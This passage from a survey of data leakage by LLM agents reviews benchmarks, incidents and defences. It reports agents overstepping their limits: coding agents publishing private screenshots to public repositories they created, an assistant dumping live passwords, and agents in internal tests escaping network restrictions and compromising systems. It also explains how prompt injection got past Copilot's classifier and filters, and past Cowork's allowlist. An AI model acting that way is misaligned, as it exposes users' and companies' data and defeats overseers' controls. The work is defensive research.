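*Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a simulated mail assistant. The attacker sends one email, and the assistant saves an instruction from it to memory. When the user mentions money, health, tax, legal trouble or identity documents, perhaps many sessions later, the assistant emails the user's message to the attacker. A program rewrote each attack email for up to 40 rounds, using feedback from trial runs. With 100 harmless sessions between the attacker's email and the user's message, the attack still succeeded up to 85% of the time with GPT-5-mini and up to 100% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attack counted only if all the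 personal details in the message got out, but the program knew the assistant's system prompt, tools and memory design, which helped the attacker.

Das and colleagues also tried four defences for the memory system, which cut the attack success rate to between 0 and 5% in most set-ups. The most restrictive defence cut it to zero in all of them. How much usefulness the assistant lost depended heavily on what the user wanted it to do, and for some kinds of task the loss was prohibitive.

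SPA's answer is to store the label with the data. Suppose a user asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice, and on Tuesday to pay it, and an attacker has put a false account number in the invoice. SPA handles this as follows:

1. On Monday it saves the invoice details, their labels, and a short description of what they are.
2. On Tuesday the planning model sees only the description, so text in the invoice can't change the plan.
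3. The plan retrieves the stored details, and the original labels return with them.
4. The payment tool requires trusted input, so SPA rejects the plan before it pays anyone.

SPA would reject payment of a genuine invoice in the same way, unless somebody had marked the source as trusted.

SPA's test of this used AgentDojo's 97 tasks, split into conversations of two to five requests. With the label checks on, later plans retrieved the stored result in 89.9% of the cases where one existed, so the storage works. Task completion fell from 62.5% without the checks to 35.3% with them.

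The security result is much less informative. Attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time with the checks and 0.3% without. The 0.2% is about two runs, and the paper describes two in which the benchmark counted a success even though SPA had rejected the plan. Even when the designers let the planning model read the stored data directly, which SPA is built to prevent, attacks succeeded only 0.6% of the time. The designers acknowledge that their attack barely tests delayed injection. An attack like the one by Das and colleagues would be a better test. SPA's design should resist it because stored text never reaches the planner, but nobody has reported testing this.

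### Recipients who may read the data

A reader list records who may see a piece of data, but not for what purpose. A manager may need an employee's medical note to arrange sick leave. If the mail assistant later mentions the illness to the same manager in a message about promotions, the label permits it, though most people would call it a leak. FlowSeal misses this kind of leak and more, because it always allows writes to recipients the user has listed as trusted, whatever the message contains. A more precise label would include the purpose, but the system would then need a way to determine the purpose of each message.

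### Requests that look like ordinary work

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* studies recipients who aren't entitled to the data and get it by asking in an unusual way. In its running example, an agent working for a woman named Jane holds the mental-health diagnosis of a man named Mark, and his ex-wife wants it. She has three approaches, and none of them uses prompt injection:

- She shares a document and asks the agent to fill in its section.
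- She shares a list of true and false statements about Mark and asks the agent to delete the errors. The agent writes nothing private, but whatever it leaves on the list is true.
- She asks by email for a one-word reply, while a shared page tells the agent to write the details there.

The study ran 105 scenarios three times each. The table gives the share of sensitive items that leaked. The first defence is a prompt that tells the agent to check identities and wait for consent. Earlier attacks got only 2–3% of items past it.

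| Approach | Consent prompt | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Shared document | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Correcting a list | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Separate channels | 43.8% | 2.2% |

The prompt fails because it relies on the model to notice requests for information, and these requests look like routine office work. FlowSeal's code intercepts every listed write, whether or not the agent notices such a request. When protected records might be going to an unknown recipient, it asks a separate model whether the text derives from them. With that check set to approve everything, leakage through the shared document rose to 24.9%, which shows that much of the protection depends on a language model's judgement.

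FlowSeal also withholds private data that it should release. In a test where the person concerned had been told to agree to disclosure if asked, it shared 32.7% of the items, compared with 61–86% for four prompt-based defences, mainly because its agent asked for consent less often. FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless requests in another test, but these were written to need no private information, so they don't test this.

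The researchers repeated the list attack on real Gmail and Notion accounts. The agent leaked 34.7% of the items under a defence called PrivacyChecker and none under FlowSeal. But this test counted a leak only if a sensitive fact appeared word for word in something the agent wrote to Notion. An agent that deleted the false entries and left the true ones alone would have revealed everything and scored zero. The result therefore shows that FlowSeal stopped the agent from writing the facts out, but doesn't show whether it stopped the leak by omission.

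The study dismisses Fides on the mistaken ground, noted earlier, that the language model does all the policy enforcement. In Fides, ordinary code compares the labels with the policy, so the ex-wife could fool the model completely without changing the result of that comparison. The study didn't test Fides, partly because Fides's code didn't fit the benchmark, so its performance against these requests hasn't been measured.

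Fides with its confidentiality policy should block the shared-document and separate-channel approaches, because the reader list on Mark's records would not include his ex-wife. A leak through the agent's deletions from the shared list is harder to block. The deletions contain no private text, but the model chose them after reading private records, so the request naming the entries to delete is also private. Fides would block that request if the developer had classed editing a shared page as sending information to everyone who can read the page. But a developer could easily class deletion as housekeeping, and then the leak would go through.

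### Auditing after the event

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) is the most direct attempt to measure what taint trackers miss. Its system, NeuroTaint, analyzes the log of a finished run to identify which sources influenced which actions. A company could use it to discover a leak but not to prevent one.

NeuroTaint first looks for signs that content from a source ended up in an action. It adds a unique marker to text as the agent reads it and checks whether the marker reappears. It also looks for shared strings and similar meaning, across the whole source and in smaller chunks. If it finds nothing, it uses a language model to judge whether the agent would still have taken the action if the source had been replaced with something neutral. It saves its records between sessions, so it can connect an action on Thursday to a document the agent read on Monday.

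Cai and colleagues also built a benchmark, TaintBench, with 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, data from a source is supposed to reach or influence a sink. NeuroTaint found 187 of those 200 and raised 16 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.928. A baseline modelled on Fides found 108 and raised 106 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.522. These are the results for five of the benchmark's groups:

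| How the data travelled | Cases | NeuroTaint found | Baseline found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied wording | 30 | 30 | 29 |
| Rewording over several steps | 42 | 35 | 31 |
| Influence on the agent's choice of action | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Across sessions or between agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Through a trusted or unlabelled source | 10 | 10 | 1 |

The pattern fits the weaknesses described above, but the comparison is poor evidence about Fides itself. The baseline flagged nothing on four frameworks (Google ADK, AgentScope, browser-use and Skyvern), which suggests that it wasn't connected properly. Those four account for 40 of its 92 misses. Without them, its F1 rises to about 0.58, while NeuroTaint's stays at about 0.93, so they explain only a small part of the gap.

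A bigger problem is that the baseline doesn't behave like the published design. In the loop that Costa and colleagues describe, everything a model produces after reading untrusted text is untrusted, including its choice of tool. Such a tracker should flag a redirected action even if the agent copied no words from the source, yet the baseline missed 23 of 40 such cases. The published design also labels data that tools write to storage, which should help with the cross-session cases if the store keeps the labels. TaintBench is right, however, to penalize false alarms. It counts one when a source and a sink both appear but the source didn't influence the sink. A cautious tracker is designed to flag many of these cases, a problem known as label creep.

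NeuroTaint's score may be too high. Its usual threshold for semantic similarity is 0.60, but the paper gives a stricter one of 0.95 for "safe-control policies". If this refers to the harmless scenarios, NeuroTaint was set to be less likely to raise an alarm in the cases where an alarm would be wrong. On two older benchmarks, which label unsafe actions rather than data movement, NeuroTaint and the baseline were practically tied.

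The main results also come from a weak agent model, GPT-4.1-mini. With Claude Opus 4.6 running the agents, NeuroTaint's recall fell from 93.5% to 54.7%, and the baseline's from 54.0% to 29.5%. The drop may partly reflect refusals, because TaintBench labels each scenario by what its designers intended to happen, so a refusal to pass the data on still counts as a miss. The published figures don't separate refusals from real leaks that NeuroTaint missed. Separating them would require labeling each run by what the agent actually did.

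## What do real incidents and field data show?

Real leaks are less well documented than benchmark attacks, whose designers know which ones succeeded. The public record is usually a blog post by the security company that found the problem or a notice from the company that had it. In the cases with enough detail to reconstruct, the data typically left by a route that no check covered or leaked from a company that was supposed to receive it. Few involved a filter or taint tracker that checked the data and misclassified it.

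### Two failures in Microsoft 365 Copilot

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a zero-click flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. A stranger could extract data by sending an email, without the user clicking on anything. *ai prompt injection*, an explainer by the data-security vendor Cohesity, lists it among the "confirmed production exploits" of 2025.

Microsoft had a classifier that looked for injected instructions in incoming text and a filter that removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers. Aim Labs, the research team that found the flaw, worded its email as if for a human reader, and the classifier let it through. The email also made Copilot write a link in a format that the filter didn't recognise. The user's browser then fetched an image from an address that contained private data. The browser's list of permitted sites didn't stop the request, because it went through a Microsoft service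 on the list.

"Production" means the attack worked on the real product. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected, so EchoLeak was a demonstration with no known theft.

The other failure, in early 2026, involved no attacker. Some companies had labelled emails as confidential and set a DLP policy to keep Copilot from using them, but Copilot summarised them anyway. This broke company policy, though Copilot showed the summaries only to people who could already open the emails. Microsoft blamed a fault in its code that let Copilot pick up labelled messages from the Sent Items and Drafts folders. The labels and the policy were correct, but the software didn't check one against the other in those folders. Security proofs for taint trackers assume that this check always runs.

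### Screenshots in public repositories

In 2026, coding agents published thousands of internal screenshots because they had no easy way to attach a picture to a code review. *PixelLeak*, published in September by Glow, which sells security software for AI on employees' computers, describes more than 13,000 images from over 300 organisations. Typically, a developer asked an agent to change a page and show reviewers how it looked before and after. GitHub's image upload works in a web browser, but agents use text commands, so they put the pictures in a public repository and linked to them.

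At a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, the agent created a public repository in the developer's personal account and posted screenshots that included a utility company's billing records. At a financial firm, the images showed a withdrawal screen for a named client. At a software vendor, more than a dozen agents saved the workaround as a reusable skill within a week. They then uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings, and summaries of features that were weeks or months from release. About a third of the affected organisations had developers using gitshot, a small open-source tool that publishes screenshots for code reviews. In several large organisations, the agent found this tool by itself.

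Glow warns companies not to rely on scanners to find such images, because scanners "read text, not pixels". But the location of the images was probably the bigger obstacle. In 93% of the cases, the images were in a repository that an employee had created under their own username, so a scan of the company's GitHub account would have missed them even if the scanner could read images.

A check on the agent's commands could have acted earlier. The commands to create a public repository and upload files to it reveal those actions, regardless of what the images show. A taint tracker would have labelled the agent's context private once the agent read the private code, then blocked the upload without inspecting the image. But the tracker would have had to cover shell commands, and the experimental tracking in GitHub Copilot CLI covers only selected tools from GitHub's own server.

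Glow reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code, running Opus 5, on a private copy of the game Minesweeper. The agent noted in its reasoning that the project was private and that GitHub couldn't show reviewers pictures stored there. It then created a public repository for the pictures. The agent had the information that a taint tracker would have used, but no rule compared it with the destination. The agent had apparently also been told to leave nothing in the project except one file, which made the workaround more likely than in an ordinary request.

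Glow does not report any theft, but anyone could have downloaded the images, and the manufacturer's were still online when Glow notified the company.

### Passwords and a committed credential

*'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported in November on a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review. It read all the computer's variables instead and leaked live passwords. According to the assistant's own output, it leaked production passwords and tokens for an HR system after reading entire configuration files in ten sessions.

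The admission is weaker evidence than a log of the model's commands, because a model can give a wrong account of what it did. But passwords can easily leak this way. Developers often keep them in a computer's environment variables, and one short command prints them all. The output then goes to the model's provider with the rest of the context. A filter that scans commands for secrets would find nothing, since the command contains none. The filter has to inspect the output before the model receives it, and several coding assistants don't let a hook do that. This kind of leak can happen without an attacker, and an outsider may never obtain the passwords, but the company still has to replace them.

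A leak at Together AI, which runs open-weight models for other companies, did end in theft. According to Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, one of Together's coding agents committed a credential to a public code repository. The credential gave access to a private repository of customers' prompts, which Together had collected for testing, mostly on four days in June and July. An outsider downloaded the prompts before the company reversed the change. The prompts contained customers' secrets, and the outsider tested secrets found in them, according to TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples*.

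Secret scanners are built to catch the kind of mistake the agent made. The prompts were stored on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, whose standard access tokens begin with a fixed prefix. If the credential was one of these, a scanner run before the commit would have had a good chance of recognising it. Either no scanner ran, or it missed the credential, or its warning didn't stop the commit. Warnings do sometimes fail to stop people, as they did with the CISA uploads to ChatGPT.

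The customers could have used their own filters to protect their secrets only before sending the prompts. After that, the safety of those secrets depended on how Together's staff and agents handled a test dataset.

### Leaks after the data reaches a provider

Dragos, an industrial-security company, looked for leaks of this kind by planting fake secrets in two million prompts. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that the company found three breached providers, stolen prompts and privacy settings that were ignored.

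*Dragos Canary Study* (McDaniel, 2026) describes a test in which researchers sent prompts to widely used AI services between July and November. Each prompt contained canaries, which are secrets planted to detect leaks. These were unique web links and working credentials, including keys to empty Amazon Web Services (AWS) accounts. Each canary appeared in only one request, so any later use identified the route that had leaked it. McDaniel works for GitGuardian and uses the study to promote the company's hooks for coding agents.

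The largest theft happened in late October, when attackers took every request Dragos sent to one provider during a few short windows, including a couple of hundred AWS keys (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*). Within hours they were trying some of the keys. They also looked for more credentials and tried to create user accounts for themselves. The stolen keys appeared in tens of thousands of calls to AWS. A company that reviews its filter's log the next morning would be too late to revoke such a key before attackers tried it.

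The earliest of the three breaches dated from mid-July, and none of the providers knew it had been breached until Dragos told them. The providers were processing real customers' requests, which Dragos says the attackers almost certainly copied. Dragos doesn't name the providers. Together's stolen prompts included five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted, which suggests but doesn't prove that Together was one of the three.

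Many providers offer Zero Data Retention (ZDR), a promise not to keep prompts and responses after processing a request. Attackers took some requests marked ZDR from two of the breached providers, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), a digest by the anoni.net community. A provider has to have the text to run the model on it, and an intruder can copy it at that point even if the provider doesn't keep it afterward.

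Some prompts leaked without a break-in. In marketplaces that send each request to the cheapest seller, a seller can turn on logging and read customers' prompts. The sellers that Dragos traced appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. They tried to log in to the researchers' test servers one attempt at a time.

A customer may not know which companies handle a request. McDaniel says the researchers traced about 2,000 routes from customer to model. One router forwarded traffic to an undisclosed marketplace, and several hundred routes ran through a system the researchers couldn't identify. This is a problem for taint tracking because whoever writes a confidentiality label can list the provider as a permitted reader, but not companies they don't know about.

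#### A security scanner that opened private links

Dragos also found that one Chinese AI lab's systems fetched links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of the requests marked "no data collection" or zero data retention (ZDR).

MiniMax, a Chinese developer, later gave an explanation that fits this pattern. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*, its security monitoring had extracted links from some requests, logged them and automatically opened some. MiniMax has since deleted the logged links and disabled the mechanism on the forwarding paths it has confirmed. It says it found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or responses had gone to third parties.

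If that account is right, the leak came from a security check. A link can itself be a secret, for example if it opens a shared document without a password. A scanner that opens every link can read that document, and a link that works only once may stop working before the intended recipient opens it.

#### What the study measures

Dragos put its fake secrets into the prompts on purpose, so the study measures leakage after data has reached a provider and doesn't test filters that might have removed the secrets first. A pattern filter on the customer's side would probably have caught most of the AWS keys, because they have a fixed format, but it would have caught much less of the ordinary business text in real customers' prompts. Most taint trackers wouldn't have helped, because they check tool calls and treat the call to the model as part of the system.

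The largest theft took everything sent to one provider during a few short periods and nothing outside them, so a customer's risk depends on which provider handles a request and when. The overall rate of about 0.01%, a couple of hundred stolen keys out of nearly two million prompts, is therefore a poor estimate of any one customer's risk. The number of breached providers can't be compared with the 2,000 routes either, because many routes can lead to the same provider.

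The count of thefts is also a minimum, because someone who copied the prompts but never tried the canary keys would leave no trace. Link fetches can overstate theft. They prove that software processed the prompt, but that software may be a malware scanner, and Dragos recorded large US providers returning to fetch links too. An attempt to log in with a stolen key is much better evidence of theft.

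In response to the findings, OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many providers, removed three providers and withdrew ZDR status from 125 endpoints (OpenRouter, *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers*, 2026). An endpoint is one provider's access point for one model. OpenRouter included some of the 125 as a precaution, so they are not all confirmed leaks. The three removed providers may not be the three that attackers had breached. OpenRouter says the findings showed no breach of its own systems, and it is adapting the canary method to keep running the tests.

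#### Other breaches at providers

Attackers have also reached agents' stored records. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes an intruder who exploited a flaw in SGLang, the open-source software the company uses to run models. The intruder downloaded account details for about 100 users and retrieved chat history, settings and logs from 18 agents on an old system. Two other customers had API keys exposed in logs.

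NEAR AI also offers a confidential mode, which uses protected hardware meant to keep even the server's operator from reading the data. The 18 agents ran outside that hardware, and the company confirmed that the intruder took their records. On 8 November the intruder could also have observed requests while the affected server processed them, including some in confidential mode, but the company established only that this was possible.

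In another case reported that month, a second security incident at Fireworks AI, which hosts models for other companies, exposed customer data and some chats from Notion's AI assistant, according to *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026). Notion users may never have heard of Fireworks.

### Surveys and telemetry

BlackFog, which sells software to prevent data exfiltration, paid for a survey of 400 IT security decision-makers, half in the UK and half in the US, at companies with more than 500 employees. Mitchell (2026), in *BlackFog warns approved AI tools expose sensitive data*, reports that 47% had experienced exposure of sensitive data through AI tools. Of those, 77% (about 36% of all respondents) said a company-approved tool was involved. Coker (2026), in *Half of Security Leaders Report Sensitive Data Exposure Through AI Tools*, describes the 77% as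 a share of incidents, but BlackFog's founder, Darren Williams, describes it as a share of organisations, each of which may have had several incidents.

In the survey, 56% of respondents said agents acting for employees fell outside their existing controls, rising to 70% in technology and telecoms. PixelLeak is an example of what can happen when agents fall outside those controls.

The 47% is harder to interpret. Only 48% of respondents said they could produce any record of the types of data that had left through AI tools, so many of the others may have had leaks they don't know about. Better monitoring could therefore raise a company's reported exposure even as it reduced leaks. Respondents may also have counted very different events, from one customer's name in a prompt to the theft of a database.

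Williams argues that companies need "technical controls that can stop unauthorised disclosure at the point it happens". BlackFog's business is selling such controls, and the published percentages don't show whether they work. In the survey, 56% of respondents said they backed their AI policies with comprehensive technical controls. If both percentages refer to all 400 companies, then 224 had such controls and 188 had an exposure. The table shows the two extreme ways in which these groups could overlap:

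| | Exposed, with controls | Exposed, without controls |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible overlap | 12 of 224 (5%) | 176 of 176 (100%) |
| Largest possible overlap | 188 of 224 (84%) | 0 of 176 (0%) |

The controls look almost perfect in the first case and worse than useless in the second. A breakdown of exposures by type of control would narrow this range, but it still wouldn't establish how well the controls work, because companies may buy controls after a leak, and companies with controls notice more leaks.

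Vendors' telemetry doesn't rely on people's memories, but it counts text and files that match a rule, which aren't necessarily leaks. Zscaler, which sells filtering of companies' web traffic, recorded 410 million of these matches, or DLP violations, tied to ChatGPT in a year, 99.3% more than in the year before. The total grows when people use ChatGPT more, when Zscaler gains customers or when administrators add rules. It also includes false alarms. If 8% of the violations were genuine, as in the search of chatbot conversations for API keys, there would be about 33 million real ones, compared with 328 million if 80% were genuine. The total also omits any data that Zscaler's rules failed to recognise.

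*Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (Raz, Putrevu and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure with a clearer denominator from Cyberhaven, which sells software that tracks company data. Cyberhaven's telemetry covers seven million workers, and the company classed 34.8% of the data they submitted to AI tools as sensitive. Workers presumably submitted most of this data for their jobs, and the 34.8% includes cases where nothing leaked, such as an employee pasting a customer's complaint into an assistant that the company has approved for customer data. The figure is good evidence that sensitive data often reaches AI tools, but it doesn't measure how often a filter stops the harmful cases.

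### The missing blocking rate

A field blocking rate would be the share of real exfiltration attempts that a check stops:

blocking rate = *b* / (*b* + *m*)

where *b* is the number of attempts the check blocked and *m* is the number it missed. A filter's log can give *b*, once somebody has removed the false alarms. It can't give *m*, because the filter doesn't record a leak that it failed to recognise.

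A filter's log can't show what share of leaks the filter stopped, because it doesn't record the ones that got past. A company's filter that blocked 90 genuine leaks in a year would have stopped 90% of all leaks if 10 others got out, but only 9% if 910 did. Incident reports describe some of the misses, but not how many similar leaks a filter prevented elsewhere.

To estimate how many leaks a filter misses, a company needs a way to find leaks that doesn't depend on the filter. For example, investigators could read a random sample of outgoing messages. If they found 40 leaks and the filter had flagged 20 of them, its recall would be about 50%. Leaks are rare, so they might have to read a very large sample. The estimate would be too high if the investigators and the filter overlooked the same things, such as a paraphrase of a confidential plan. The evidence may also be gone by the time investigators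 look for it. Raz and colleagues note that companies often can't determine whether a particular document went to a particular AI service.

A company would also need a comparison without the filter, because the model or another control stops some attempts anyway. It could randomly assign agents to two groups, one where the filter blocks requests and one where it only logs them, and plant the same 100 attacks in each. Suppose 40 attacks succeed in the logging group and 10 in the blocking group. The filter prevented about 30 of 40 leaks, or 75%. Its log might contain many more than 30 blocked requests, since an agent can retry a blocked request several times.

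Nobody appears to have published a field rate of this kind for LLM agents. Vendors publish how many matches their filters found, how fast the filters run, or how many customers worry about leaks.

Dragos's method could supply part of what is missing. The researchers knew which secrets they had sent and could detect some thefts without help from the provider. A company could plant fake secrets, or canaries, in its agents' mailboxes and files, and randomly choose which agents get a blocking filter. Because the canaries are fake, the company wouldn't have to let real data leak from the agents without one. This would work best for keys and links, because a thief who uses one triggers an alert. A fake memo about layoffs would work much less well, because someone can read it and act on it without contacting a server the company controls.

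## What can stop the leaks that filters and labels miss?

A company can prevent some leaks by keeping passwords away from the model, limiting which servers an agent can reach, or giving the agent less data. These defences work without recognising sensitive text or tracking where it came from. Each blocks only certain leaks, so the mail assistant would need several.

### Keeping credentials out of the context

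An agent can't leak a key it never receives. A credential broker holds the key outside the agent's environment and adds it to a request on the way out. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for healthcare agents, runs a broker beside each agent:

1. The agent sends the broker an ordinary request with no key.
2. The broker applies its limits on destination, message size and number of requests.
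3. It adds the key and forwards the request to the outside service.
4. It returns the service's answer to the agent.

The coding assistant that printed live HR passwords could not have done so if it had used a broker for them. A broker would also address the main weakness in agent skills, debugging output, which accounts for 73.5% of the vulnerabilities reported in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*. But *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) reports that many frameworks still tell developers to keep keys in unencrypted environment variables.

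Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested a broker made by their employer, Corvic AI. Code inside the agent's sandbox called GitHub without a key, and GitHub accepted the call because the broker had added one. The code then searched environment variables and common file locations for the key, and sent requests to three services that echo back whatever they receive. It never found the key, and all 16 checks passed. A connection to another service failed because the broker put the key in the wrong part of the request, but this leaked nothing. The test was small and didn't cover redirects or a compromised destination.

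The agent can still misuse the access a broker gives it. If the key allows public posts, an injected instruction can make the agent post private data through the broker. Kenney and colleagues used their own judgement to score each threat out of 25. With the broker, the score for pasted secrets fell from 25 to 4, but the score for connections with too many privileges fell only from 20 to 15. A broker can reduce misuse by checking what each request does. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a proxy that checks that Claude Code is pushing only to the permitted branch before attaching the real GitHub token.

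None of this protects the layoffs email, which the mail assistant has to read in order to summarise it.

### Limiting where data can go

A destination allowlist lets an agent contact only named servers. It checks where data is going rather than what the data contains, so it can block a paraphrase or a screenshot as easily as a plain password. In the *Silent Egress* tests, an allowlist blocked all 30 attempts.

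An allowlist can also help when an attacker tricks the user. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026, in which a researcher persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code. Alongside ordinary setup steps, the prompt included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server, which Claude followed in 24 of 25 runs. A taint tracker would normally treat the prompt as trusted because it came from the user, so a policy that checks only integrity would allow the transfer, while a network allowlist would block it regardless of who wrote the prompt.

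A domain allowlist can leak data when a permitted service can pass it on. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, has to contact Anthropic's own servers. An outside researcher put a file in the user's folder that contained hidden instructions and an API key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to that account. The allowlist permitted the upload because the destination was Anthropic. Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that accepts only the session's own token, and now thinks of allowing a domain as allowing every function the domain offers.

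Other products have had the same problem. EchoLeak sent data through a permitted Microsoft service, and Willison pointed out that the default allowlist in Google's coding tool Antigravity included a site where anyone can set up a log of incoming requests. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a case with no outside attacker. During internal training and tests at OpenAI, agents got around network restrictions and communicated between separate sandboxes through a shared service for downloading software packages. They later compromised systems at Hugging Face and OpenAI.

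A stricter allowlist can name exact web addresses instead of whole sites. *How OpenAI prevents URL based data exfiltration in ChatGPT AI agents* reports that OpenAI pointed out a weakness of site lists, that many reputable sites redirect visitors elsewhere. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, ChatGPT freely opens addresses that OpenAI's crawler has already found, but treats an address the model has just made up as unsafe. A secret from the current conversation therefore can't be part of an approved address. The choice of address can still reveal a little. An attacker with 1,024 pages in the crawler's index could learn up to log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits from which page the agent opens.

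A list of allowed servers does very little to stop leaks from the mail assistant, because the list has to include the mail server, which will deliver to anyone. The company would have to restrict recipients instead, and the assistant would then need an exception to write to a new customer.

### Narrower permissions and separate sessions

Companies often give agents more access than their tasks require. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, gives the examples of a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. It recommends limiting permissions to the task and having credentials expire when the task is done. In the PixelLeak cases, agents published screenshots by creating public repositories. Few developers would need an agent to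 do this, and withholding that permission would have stopped many of the leaks without any need to inspect the images.

However, permissions are less specific than tasks. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed inside the permitted workspace but did more than they were asked to. Agents are also designed to look for another way when a request is denied, so a company has to block the alternatives too.

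Separate sessions keep private data away from untrusted text. The user could research suppliers in a session with no access to mail, then write to the chosen supplier in another. A malicious web page could take over the first session, but that session would contain nothing private. OpenAI's Atlas browser has a similar "logged out mode", in which the agent acts without the user's credentials. Willison calls it "very smart" and often works the same way with coding agents.

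This doesn't work for an inbox, where strangers' text and private messages arrive together. The company could have one agent read the mail and another act on its summary, but the summary can pass an injected instruction to the second agent. Anthropic warns that this becomes more dangerous if the second agent trusts the summary more than the original email. Saved memory can also carry information between sessions that the user meant to keep apart.

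### Asking a person

A person can stop a leak that every rule allows, but only if they notice it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a coding study in which 1,053 testers hired by a research vendor approved or refused an agent's commands. Partway through, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

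An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught only six that it missed, which would raise the total to 943 (89.6%). On this evidence, a person who reviews every command adds almost nothing to the classifier. But the testers weren't working on their own code, and people might be more careful when they are. Anthropic was also arguing for its own product. The fall from 17% to 5% fits approval fatigue, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked quickly from the start.

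Outside the study, users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, which could be reasonable if nearly all the commands were harmless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests that people engage more with a few large decisions than with many small ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that human attention is limited, so a system that asks five times can be safer than one that asks 300 times. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries.

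Prompts also often lack the information needed to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to the incident in 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of these, actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't explain what the command would do (some reports had both problems). A request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that the important fact may lie outside the action. A request to send a project summary looks harmless to a user who has forgotten that the assistant also read the layoffs email. A taint tracker can put that fact in the prompt, and Prudentia showed that a tracker can also reduce the number of prompts.

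Automatic review also misses some violations. Anthropic's classifier, even after it was strengthened, missed 7% of a set of synthetic attacks from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which automatic permission systems missed some attempts to exceed an agent's authority when the user's request was ambiguous.

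### Canaries

The remaining measures try to detect a leak in progress. A June 2026 prototype by Chauhan and Revankar combines canaries, a probe of the model's internal activity, and a running leakage score.

The prototype plants fake keys in the model's context and searches the output for them. Suppose the model can see *m* real keys and *k* canaries, and an attacker gets it to reveal one at random. If the detector misses a share *b* of leaked canaries, then

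P(detection) = *k* / (*m* + *k*) × (1 − *b*)

With 2 real keys, 8 canaries and a miss rate of 5%, the company detects 8/10 × 0.95 = 76% of such leaks. Another 10 canaries would raise the figure to 85.5%. No number of canaries can raise it above 95%, because the detector misses 5% of leaked canaries.

The formula fails if the attacker can recognise the real key. If the context describes one key as the password for the payments database, the attacker can ask for that one, and the eight canaries are no help. Making the fakes look realistic doesn't solve this, because the surrounding text is what identifies the real key.

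A broker solves this problem by keeping real keys out of the context, so *m* is 0 and the formula gives 95%. Any key the attacker obtains is also worthless. The prototype is designed similarly, with real credentials in a separate store that only the tool software reads. Canaries still can't detect a leak that doesn't include one, such as a paraphrase of the layoffs email.

### Activation probes

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it reads and writes. The prototype's probe examines them before the model produces any output, so it doesn't matter how the model would have disguised the key.

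The probe reads activations from the last quarter of the model's layers at the end of the prompt. It can't use the activations at the key, because the model processes text in order and a later request can't affect them. The probe measures how far the activations are from their usual values on harmless prompts, and a small neural network turns these distances into a score.

In Chauhan and Revankar's tests on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probe had an AUROC of 0.998, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Searching the output for the exact secret (substring matching) scored 0.73. The probe wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless prompts.

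The probe's near-perfect score comes from a controlled test in which the researchers knew where the credentials were. On a held-out mix of public attack prompts, the probe detected 88% of attacks. The full prototype detected 94%, with a false-positive rate of 1.8%. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, about one in 20 of the prototype's alarms would be real.

A company also needs access to the model's activations to run the probe, and providers of closed models don't normally give customers that access. Without the probe, the prototype detected 71% of attacks. Nobody has tested whether a probe trained on one model works on another.

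### Running leakage scores

The running score is meant for secrets that leak a little at a time. After each reply, the software estimates how many bits the reply revealed about the secret and adds that estimate to a total. It blocks the reply if the total reaches a budget, which was 10 bits in the main test. This method detected the leaks in 90% of the 50 synthetic conversations.

The score can't catch a fast leak. The estimator compares the real secret with 16 alternatives, which limits each reply's score to log₂ 17, or about 4.1 bits. Two replies can add at most 8.2 bits, even if the first contains the whole key. The prototype relies on the probe and the canaries to catch fast leaks.

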